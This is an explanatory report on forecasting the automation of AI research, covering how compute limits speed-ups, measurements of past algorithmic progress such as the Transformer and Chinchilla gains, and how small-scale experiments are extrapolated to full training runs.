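# Forecasting the Automation of AI Research: The Role of Compute and the Difficulty of Judging Research Progress

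## What is AI research automation, and why does compute matter to forecasting it?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code, and they now use those models to do much of their own work. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes how this work is divided between AI and people. AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

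A more capable AI system can do more research, and that research can produce a more capable AI system. AISI uses the term *recursive self-improvement* only when this loop runs without human help. Some companies apply it more loosely to any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the outlet that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, which counts as recursive self-improvement under the looser definition. Nobody has shown the loop running without human help. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research institute RAND found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

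Many forecasts extrapolate the rising share of research that AI systems do until it reaches 100%. That share alone doesn't determine how much faster AI would then improve, because research requires more than labor. The main other input is compute, the amount of computation used, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications.

### The stages of a research project

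Suppose a team at an AI company wants its next language model to handle long documents with less computation. A part of the model called attention compares each word with every word before it, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. One researcher suggests sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. This would reduce the computation, but the model might miss a relevant word.

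Choosing this question over fifty others takes labour but hardly any compute. It also takes *research taste*, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The team then designs an experiment by deciding how large a model to train, how much data to use, and how to measure success. This is labour too, though the available compute already limits the plan. Training a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the data takes roughly a hundredth of the compute, so the team will start small.

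Someone then writes the code and debugs it. Once it works, the team runs it on the cluster, a large group of linked chips, to train one small model with sparse attention and, for comparison, one with ordinary attention. This step relies mainly on compute. People schedule the jobs and watch for faults, but they spend most of the time waiting.

Suppose the sparse model uses a third less compute and performs very slightly worse. The difference could be chance, a bug or a real defect, and working out which takes more labour and often more runs. Finally, the team decides whether to scale up. This may take one meeting, but it commits far more compute than all the earlier steps, and the team has to guess whether a saving in a small model will hold in one that needs thousands of times the compute.

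Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI and sorted their work into stages much like these. He also recorded how easily they thought AI could take over each stage.

| Stage | Main input | Prospects of automation in Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Labour | Harder |
| Designing the experiment | Labour | Unclear |
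| Writing and debugging code | Labour, with small test runs | Easier, except for work on efficiency (unclear) |
| Running it on the cluster | Compute, with some labour | Easier for monitoring, unclear for organising the runs |
| Reading the result | Labour | Harder |
| Deciding whether to scale up | Labour to decide, compute to carry it out | No separate rating |

Six of the eight stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important to a project, and they described this work as quick. All eight called engineering and debugging time-consuming, and one estimated five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. So the work that looked easiest to automate took up much of the time, while some of the work that looked hardest to automate was quick but had a large effect on the project. Eight people are a small sample, and some of their expectations are out of date. One of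 them thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper bound, and only two expected agents to implement experiments from plain descriptions within five years, though agents were doing a good deal of that after two years. The ordering of the stages has held up better. In AISI's account of late 2026, people still set priorities and judge results.

The trial runs in this story use *experimental compute*, which is compute for testing ideas, including ones that fail, before or alongside the main training run. The main run, which produces the finished model, uses *training compute*. If sparse attention works, the company gets an equally good model with less compute. This is *software progress*, which means any improvement in AI that does not come from more compute, including better data and better post-training (the further training a model gets after its main run). *Algorithmic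 progress* is the part of software progress that comes from better architectures and training methods. It includes sparse attention but not a cleaner collection of training texts.

### Automation and acceleration

*Research automation* means the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do without human help. *Research acceleration* means how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI systems help with the research. A company can automate much of its research while its AI capabilities improve only slightly faster.

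Suppose the sparse-attention project takes 100 days. The team works for 60 of them, on ten tasks of six days each, and waits for the cluster for the other 40. Now suppose AI agents take over nine of the ten tasks and finish them instantly. The project still takes 46 days, six of human work and 40 of waiting, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast even though AI has automated 90% of the tasks. If agents take over the tenth task as well, the 40 days of waiting remain, and the project is 2.5 times as fast as it was originally.

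In general, let *w* be the share of the original time that goes on waiting for compute, and let *a* be the share of the labour that AI does instantly. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*))

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/*w*, however close *a* comes to 1. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, from the study of programs in which only some parts can run in parallel. Automating 90% of the labour gives a tenfold speed-up only if researchers never wait for a run to finish.

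Real projects depart from this in several ways. Four of Owen's interviewees pointed out that someone has to check an unreliable AI system's work. If each automated task needed a day of checking, the project would go back up to 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But if agents made the training code twice as efficient, the wait would halve and the project would finish in 26 days, nearly four times as fast. Researchers freed by automation could also start other projects. The company would then get more experiments done in a year if its cluster had idle chips; otherwise, the new projects would have to wait for chips.

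Figures on how much AI research is automated do not by themselves show how fast it is progressing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. As CityNews explained, the company means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. This is a looser standard than working without human help, and the figure measures a share of work, not a rate of progress. Anthropic's engineers also merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, but the company notes that such figures probably overstate the real gain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues saw empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but found it less clear how much this would accelerate AI capabilities.

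### The premises of the extrapolation

The usual route from automation to very fast progress has four premises:

1. AI systems complete ever longer research tasks.
2. Research labour therefore grows rapidly, because a company can run many copies of a system that does a researcher's work.
3. More research labour brings proportionally faster progress.
4. Faster progress improves the AI systems, which can then do still more of the research.

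Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the sequence of events that optimists lay out in scenarios such as *AI 2027*. AI first becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. Within months, it generates its own training material and finds a learning method as efficient as a human's. It can transform the world less than a year after automating its own improvement.

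There is good evidence that AI systems can complete longer tasks than before, at least in software. The usual measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems: Anthropic's models of early 2025 managed tasks that take human engineers a little under an hour, and those of mid-2026 managed tasks that take more than a working day. Using the stricter standard of tasks that agents complete reliably, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the length at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

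Labour growth is more of a projection. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading company will grow from the single-digit thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. The added AI workers would need chips to run on, so they would compete with experiments for the same hardware. Three of Owen's interviewees raised this problem in 2024, and suggested that a company with spare compute might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

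The argument depends mostly on the step from labour to progress. If progress rose in proportion to labour, a workforce a hundred times larger would make a year's progress in under four days. Careful proponents do not need to assume this. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) allow that research effort has diminishing returns, but argue that a feedback loop of AI improving AI software could overcome them even without additional chips. It would do so if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency (usually written *r* > 1). They also consider two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the compute-intensive experiments that better algorithms often require, and conclude that workarounds could exist for both. Bengio and colleagues are less committal, and think it plausible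 that progress to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

### Compute and hindsight

Experts who look at the same trends expect very different things. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI research automation in July 2025, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains the assumptions behind the participants' disagreements about how far automation could go. Two assumptions about the past matter a great deal here, and both are open to doubt.

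One explanation for past AI progress is that researchers' work produced it, so more of the same work would produce more progress. But compute grew over the same period, which let developers train larger models and run larger experiments. If a company's staff doubled while its compute grew tenfold, we can't tell from its record what the extra staff would have achieved on the old chips. Some improvements may also help only in large models, in which case no number of researchers could have found their value by testing small ones. If growing compute caused much of the progress that forecasters credit to researchers, then a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would make less progress than they expect.

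The other assumption is that people know which research mattered. A company would release sparse attention in a model that also had new data, a longer training run and a dozen other changes. The team believes it knows why this model is better than the last one. If the team is wrong, it may automate the wrong kind of work, and an AI system that learns research taste from the team's records will learn the same mistake. Outsiders have even less evidence. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from the leading companies on how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or on how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

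According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister, also on 30 November 2026, that a shortage of compute and AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results were among the things that could slow progress.

### Why governments and companies want the answer

Governments care about the speed of AI research because their safeguards take time. AISI points out that faster research would bring forward capabilities that people can use for cyberattacks or biological misuse, and could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test protections. The institute warned in its letter, while acknowledging considerable uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to supervise and restrain them if development continues as it is, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls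 for global action*.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose safety policies cover risks from autonomous AI improvement. In *AI #193*, the blogger thezvi quoted a warning from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The warning says that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The phrase "attributable to AI" is hard to apply because Anthropic has to separate the progress caused by AI systems doing research from the progress that came with larger computing clusters.

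## How much past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If an old method needs 3 × 10^18 FLOP to train a model to some level of performance and a new one needs 10^18, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3. Performance here usually means *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen before. A model with a loss of 5.3 is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

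Some algorithmic improvements save a larger share of compute the larger the training run. With these *scale-dependent improvements*, a company's algorithms can seem to get better every year just because its clusters grow, even if nobody there has found anything new. Forecasters have often assumed instead that the savings are fixed, so a trick that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small model would also save two-thirds in a large one, and further progress would require new tricks. Before extrapolating the past pace of algorithmic progress, we need to know which kind of improvement produced it.

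### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known measurement is in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 instead of training their own. The data cover 103 Transformers, the design behind today's models, and 127 other models. Most of the others were recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

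They fitted a *scaling law* to this record, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens it was trained on. Bigger models and more text both lower the loss. Their equation also included the year of publication, and each extra year had the same effect as multiplying the parameters and tokens by a fixed factor. If a 2020 model had a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same size and amount of data, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. By this estimate, the compute required to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a reduction of 2.83x a year and about 22,000x over the whole period.

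This looked like a steady stream of inventions, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, was only one of them. According to the equation, the Transformer's advantage at the same size and data was worth about 7x in compute. Gains multiply in this model, so it is natural to compare their logarithms, and log 7 / log 20,000 is about 20% of the total gain. The Transformer was therefore worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues warned that this could understate the Transformer's importance if it also made ever more compute easier to use well.

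The warning matters because compute grew throughout the period, which makes a gain that grows with compute very hard to distinguish from one that comes with time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Even if nobody improved the algorithms between those years, the method would show an extra tenfold improvement, or about 39% a year.

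### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000x gain by experiment. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or swap one component to measure its contribution. In a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced a newer component with an older one, retuned the size of the training steps, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that threshold because it was the lowest that every version could reach.

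| Newer component | Its job | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Transforms values inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| Normalisation before each main step | Keeps values in a workable range | The same normalisation after the step | 1.87x |
| AdamW | Updates the parameters during training | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |
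| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the training steps over time | Other schedules | Under 1.05x |

Each of these improves efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain is smaller than the separate figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55x as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33x. When they included the switch from LSTMs, multiplication predicted 21.7x and they measured 7.9x. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, which would lead one to overestimate how much engines had improved. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers, or in a company's internal list of efficiency improvements,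 could overstate progress in the same way.

For components that are hard to test in small models, they relied on other people's results. They allowed 2x for mixture-of-experts designs (discussed below), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives 75.8x. Even this generous small-scale total is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000x they were trying to account for.

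### LSTMs and Transformers at growing scale

The missing factor could come from improvements that look small in small models. To test this, the team trained a series of Transformers, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and a series of LSTMs over a similar range. Both series used the same dataset and tokenizer and 40 tokens of text per parameter, but the team tuned the training steps separately for each. The final experiments took three days on eight chips and reached roughly 10^17 FLOP. The team then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, which used about 100,000 times as much compute.

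In both series the loss fell along a *power law*, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The slope, or exponent, was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so ten times as much compute removed about 14% of the avoidable loss from an LSTM and 19% from a Transformer. This difference is modest for a single tenfold increase in compute, but it compounds with each additional one.

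The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and the authors concluded that the components in the table are essentially scale-independent. That is a fair first approximation, but a difference of 0.004 in the exponent, if real and persistent, would still double the modern version's advantage between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Several of the table's "constant" gains may therefore depend slightly on scale too.

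### Why different exponents make the gain grow

Leave aside the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and suppose that loss L falls with training compute C as follows:

old method: L = A · C^(−a)

new method: L = B · C^(−b)

A and B are constants that set the starting level, and a and b are the exponents. Someone trains a model with the new method and compute C, and gets a loss of B · C^(−b). To match it, the old method needs an amount of compute, C_old, for which

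A · C_old^(−a) = B · C^(−b)

Solving for C_old gives (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a). The compute-equivalent gain is C_old divided by C:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant, as forecasters used to assume. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute even though neither method has changed.

The first version of the paper reported that Transformers beat LSTMs by about 6x at 10^15 FLOP and 28x at 10^17. The gain grew 4.7 times as compute grew 100 times, or roughly as C^0.33, where C is compute. That is 2.2 times for every tenfold increase in compute. The paper puts a 2023 training run at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Extending this trend to that scale gives a gain of about 1,400x, even with no new ideas after the Transformer.

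In the formula above, C is the new method's compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead define the gain in terms of the old method's compute, which changes the exponent to 1 − a/b. With their measured slopes of 0.067 and 0.093, the exponent is 0.39 by the first formula and 0.28 by theirs. Their revised gains of 7.9x near 10^15 FLOP and 29x at 10^17 fit an exponent of 0.28.

The derivation simplifies in several ways. Real text is never fully predictable, so the power law holds only for the loss above a floor, set at 1.9 after a fit to the data. The derivation also assumes that each model is trained as well as possible at every size. This is doubtful for LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might steepen the LSTM's line and shrink the gap. Most importantly, the derivation assumes that the lines stay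 straight over five more orders of magnitude. The Transformer slope agrees with another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106, but researchers at Google DeepMind found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other strongly scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must be trained on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended using most new compute to make models bigger. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

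DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and concluded in 2022 that, as compute grows, model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. By their published constants, ten times the compute calls for a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. They predicted that the best use of the compute behind their earlier model, Gopher, would have been a model a quarter of the size trained on four times the text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

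Gundlach and colleagues used the two published rules to calculate how much compute the correction saves, assuming DeepMind's formula is correct. The saving is almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, about 1.2x at 10^20, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 9x at 2 × 10^23. So hardly anyone could have noticed the mistake in the smaller runs, but at the largest of these scales it would waste nearly nine-tenths of the compute. The calculation also assumes that older developers followed Kaplan's rule, though Gundlach writes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that they may have trained much less efficiently than that.

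### How much of the 22,000x the experiments account for

In November 2025 the team put these pieces together and accounted for 6,930x, with scale-dependent improvements making up close to 90% of it. Gundlach and colleagues repeat both figures in the abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. A later revision of the full paper lowers the total to 3,360x:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, by logarithm |
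|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7x | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6x | 12% |

This total falls short of the 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the slopes could explain the gap. The largest disagreement is over the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues credited with a fifth of all progress and Gundlach and colleagues with almost three-quarters.

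The total is much less certain than the ranking. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two slopes by 25%, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, gave totals from 485x to 35,860x. Changing the slope without that restriction gave totals from 17x to 2.16 million x. In every case, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the gains. The experiments therefore don't establish that the true figure is 3,360x, or that 22,000x was wrong as a measure of how compute requirements changed, but they do give good reason to think that a few changes, multiplied by growing compute, can produce a trend that looks like a steady flow of inventions.

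MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of data. It describes an analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 that separated the effects of compute, progress shared across the field, and techniques particular to one company. Compute alone accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and algorithms mattered considerably more away from it. Because this is a statistical attribution across models that differ in many ways, it cannot show how much a given algorithm would have helped with less compute.

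### If training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, considers a world in which researchers made all the same discoveries but no training run ever exceeded 10^18 FLOP. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the paper to compare a total gain of 155x in that world with 21,400x at the compute levels companies actually reached. Forethought converts these gains into doubling times of about 13 months and 7 months, respectively.

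Those doubling times assume that the gains took place between 2017 and 2025. Gundlach dates the 155x gain to 2012–2023, which is 1.58x a year, or a doubling roughly every 18 months. His dates make more sense, because the starting point is an LSTM that people could have built in 2012. The choice of dates affects the comparison less than it affects the doubling times. 155x is 7.3 doublings and 21,400x is 14.4, so over any common period, fixing compute at 10^18 FLOP would have roughly halved the pace of algorithmic progress.

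The other headline figure, that scale-dependent improvements made up 90% of progress, counts the entire gain from the Transformer, including the part that already appears in tiny models. It therefore doesn't mean that 90% of progress would have vanished without more compute. At 10^18 FLOP, about half of the progress remains, measured in doublings. Less remains at 10^16 FLOP, where the revised paper puts the total at only about 20x, below the 32x it projects from a decade of better hardware.

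On the other hand, nearly all of the 155x comes from that single switch to Transformers. Without it, as Forethought points out, the doubling time at fixed compute becomes vastly longer. By Gundlach's reckoning, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of only 2.85x from 2019 to 2023, about 1.3x a year. So the average rate at fixed compute isn't a rate that researchers could count on in a typical year. It depends on how often they find something as important as the Transformer, and one such discovery in eleven years is too few to estimate that. (What follows for a future in which compute stops growing is a separate question, to which a later section turns.)

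### Possible errors in both directions

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest case in which the paper may understate scale dependence. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so they can have far more parameters without a matching increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues surveyed five comparisons with ordinary "dense" models, settled on a constant gain of at most 2x, and left a dedicated scaling study to future work.

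Forethought cites two papers on scaling laws that found much larger gains from mixture-of-experts models. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps rising with compute. These estimates conflict, because a gain that was already 20x at 10^20 would be even larger at 10^22. Other comparisons may have found smaller gains because they trained both kinds of model with the same amount of text for each parameter used on a token. A mixture-of-experts model needs more text per parameter than a dense model does, so using the same ratio puts it at a disadvantage. If the true gain at 2023 scale were 7x and it multiplied with the other gains, the total would rise from 3,360x to nearly 12,000x, and the scale-dependent share would rise from 88% to about 97%.

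The ablations may also have missed other improvements because the tests were so small. The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, whereas a current model may process hundreds of thousands. The authors expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text. Byrnes lists a group of methods that make long texts practical to process, which the paper doesn't test. He considers these methods very important but cannot quantify their effect. He also finds it odd that two changes could explain so much of the measured progress when such methods should account for some of it.

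Errors in the opposite direction are also possible. Some tricks help only at one size, or help less as models grow. Forethought mentions a paper in which filtering training data helped at low compute but was worse than not filtering once there was enough compute. The paper by Gundlach and colleagues covers mainly innovations that became famous, which are disproportionately the ones that kept working as compute grew. Ideas that looked good in small models and then failed in larger ones don't appear in a history of progress.

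### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

All of these experiments measure *pretraining*, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text, and the history stops in 2023. Much of the progress since then came from post-training. The most important new method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model works through problems step by step, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models also cost much more to run.

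The method may well depend on scale, because it has nothing to reinforce until the model sometimes succeeds. If a model makes 64 attempts at each problem and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt, it will solve fewer than 1% of the problems. If its chance is 1 in 10, it will solve almost all of them. Forethought reports that in several studies small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger models trained for longer, and that training small models this way failed to teach them a wide enough variety of approaches.

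However, a method that needs a minimum level of competence might give no gain below that level and a constant gain above it. In that case, growing compute would have made the method work, but further growth wouldn't improve it. Nobody has measured whether the gain is closer to constant above the threshold or keeps growing with compute. Gundlach and colleagues related compute to compute-equivalent gain for pretraining, but Forethought knows of no study that does this for reinforcement learning.

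Such a study would be difficult because reinforcement learning is the last stage of a long process, so its effect depends on the data, the pretraining and any intermediate training that came before. Researchers would also have to vary at least two amounts of compute, that of the original model and that of the reinforcement learning itself. And the main benefit may be that a model gets better at tasks unlike the ones it practised on, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning and other important post-training methods are strongly scale-dependent, but concedes that there is no conclusive evidence. That assessment seems about right if the claim is only that some scale dependence exists, but the evidence for a strong and continuing effect is weaker.

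### Estimates of the yearly rate

Several other people have estimated the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and their answers differ enormously. Gundlach used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contributors document each record, which makes the source of each gain unusually clear. To estimate progress since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, he combined these records with a 2024 replication of that model.

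Byrnes made a rough estimate from the literature for changes to the core learning algorithm, such as new architectures and optimizers, that came after the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He also discusses a guess about the whole field that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end. It combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on an index of many capability tests.

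| Estimate | What falls in cost | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Training with a given core method, since 2018 | About 1.3x |
| Gundlach, paper at 10^18 FLOP | Reaching a given loss at fixed compute, 2012–2023 | 1.58x |
| Gundlach, speedrun | Training a small model to a fixed loss, 2019–2026 | 1.61x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a given loss as compute grows, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
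| Ho and colleagues | The same, from published results | 2.8x |
| Amodei | Reaching a given capability, 2025 | About 4x |
| MIRI | Reaching a given score on the index | 16x (median) to 60x (weighted mean) |

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. At 2.8x a year, a gain of 22,000x takes about nine and a half years, while Gundlach and colleagues spread theirs over eleven. Over eleven years, the estimate by Ho and colleagues would be 2.5x a year. Gundlach calls the near-perfect agreement between 1.58x and 1.61x suspicious. The annual rates are close, but for the four years that both cover, the speedrun data imply a gain of 6.77x and his paper's experiments only 2.85x. He suspects that contestants found tricks that don't transfer to larger models, but also that his paper missed some real innovations. If he includes better use of data, the speedrun figure rises to about 2.2x a year.

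Byrnes disputes Amodei's figure. Even a somewhat lower rate, sustained over seven years, would mean a gain of more than 3,000x, and he can find less than 10x in the core algorithms. He suspects that some gains are being counted twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers have trouble keeping them busy, the share of computing power in use might fall from 60% to 40%. When the engineers bring it back to 60%, they could call that a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips at full value would be counting the same gain again. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. But Amodei's figure is a guess without a published method, and it may include data and hardware-specific engineering, which Byrnes puts in separate categories.

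The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider an imaginary series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, identical except that each uses more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the series improves by about 63% a year. Compared with dense Transformers, assuming the constant 2x gain, it doesn't improve. The 63% comes almost entirely from compute growth. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four to five times, a gain that rises as C^0.33 grows by 64% a year. A forecaster who multiplies that 64% by future compute growth as if the two were independent will be wrong once compute growth changes.

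MIRI's much higher figure instead measures *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. For each score on the index, the author fitted a line through the compute of the models that reached it over time. The weighted mean of these lines implies that the compute needed halves every two months, and the median implies every 2.9 months. Because the test scores reflect post-training and data as well as pretraining, part of the difference from 2.8x a year may be real progress that loss doesn't capture. The author expected a lower rate than the headline figure for the following year, perhaps 20x.

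Readers of the LessWrong version argued that this was still too high. Developers may increasingly tune their models to popular tests, and test questions may leak into training data, which would make later models look more efficient than they are. The author accepted both as important limitations. Readers also objected that newer models are more often trained to reason. The author replied that this is algorithmic progress, though it may distort the comparison because a reasoning model uses extra compute for each answer.

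Catch-up can also depend on someone else's compute. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can reach a score that once required far more training compute. The small model's total doesn't include the compute used for the larger one. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason running a model of given quality has become about three times cheaper each year. If it also drives much of the catch-up in training, then 16x or 60x a year shows how fast followers can reproduce a capability that a leader has already developed, but is weak evidence of how fast the leader would advance with the same chips.

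Even the moderate estimates are shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that they rest on limited observational data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most software progress might be due to better data. The most direct evidence on the pace of algorithmic discovery at fixed compute is still a set of small models that Gundlach's team trained in three days.

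## How do researchers find out which ideas will work at full scale?

Gundlach's team compared LSTMs with Transformers in small models when researchers already knew which worked better at full scale. A company choosing a method for its next model doesn't know this in advance, and it can't try every candidate in a main training run because the largest runs use too much compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest pretraining runs. Researchers therefore test ideas in models that use thousands of times less compute, and extrapolate the results to full scale.

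### From small runs to the main run

As in the sparse-attention example, a team usually starts with one or two comparisons between small models trained with the old method and the new one. These comparisons take little compute and are meant to weed out ideas that plainly fail.

If the new method looks promising, the team trains a series of larger models with each method, perhaps using ten times as much compute for each model as for the one before. It should also retune the settings for each model. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and its best value changes as models grow.

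Next, the team fits a scaling curve to each series:

loss = E + k · C^(−a)

This is the same power law as before, with the unavoidable part of the loss, E, added back. The team estimates E, k and a from its runs, then extends the curve to the compute C of the main run. It favours the method with the lower predicted loss, but also considers whether training is stable and how much the finished model will cost to run. Before committing, the team may check the prediction with one more run at a few percent of full scale.

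Scaling-law experiments use little compute compared with the main run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that Meta used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP on these experiments for its Llama 3 models. According to Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final run for the largest of those models took about 31 million hours on H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the run used roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the experiments used less than 0.2% as much compute as the run they helped to plan.

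### How a better method can lose every test

Suppose a company has always used method A, and a researcher proposes method B. The company plans a main run of 10^25 FLOP, and the team tests both methods at four smaller sizes. Unknown to the team, the methods follow these curves exactly, where c is compute in units of 10^18 FLOP:

A: loss = 1.8 + 1.50 · c^(−0.050)

B: loss = 1.8 + 1.56 · c^(−0.055)

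| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with A | Loss with B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.300 | 3.360 | +0.060 |
| 10^19 | 3.137 | 3.174 | +0.038 |
| 10^20 | 2.991 | 3.011 | +0.019 |
| 10^21 | 2.862 | 2.867 | +0.005 |
| 10^25 (main run) | 2.470 | 2.443 | −0.027 |

A has the lower loss in all four tests. At the smallest size, B needs about twice as much compute to match A. But B's loss falls slightly faster as compute increases, and the curves cross just above 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. In the main run, A would need 2.3 times as much compute to match B. If the team could measure losses perfectly, it could see all this from its fitted curves.

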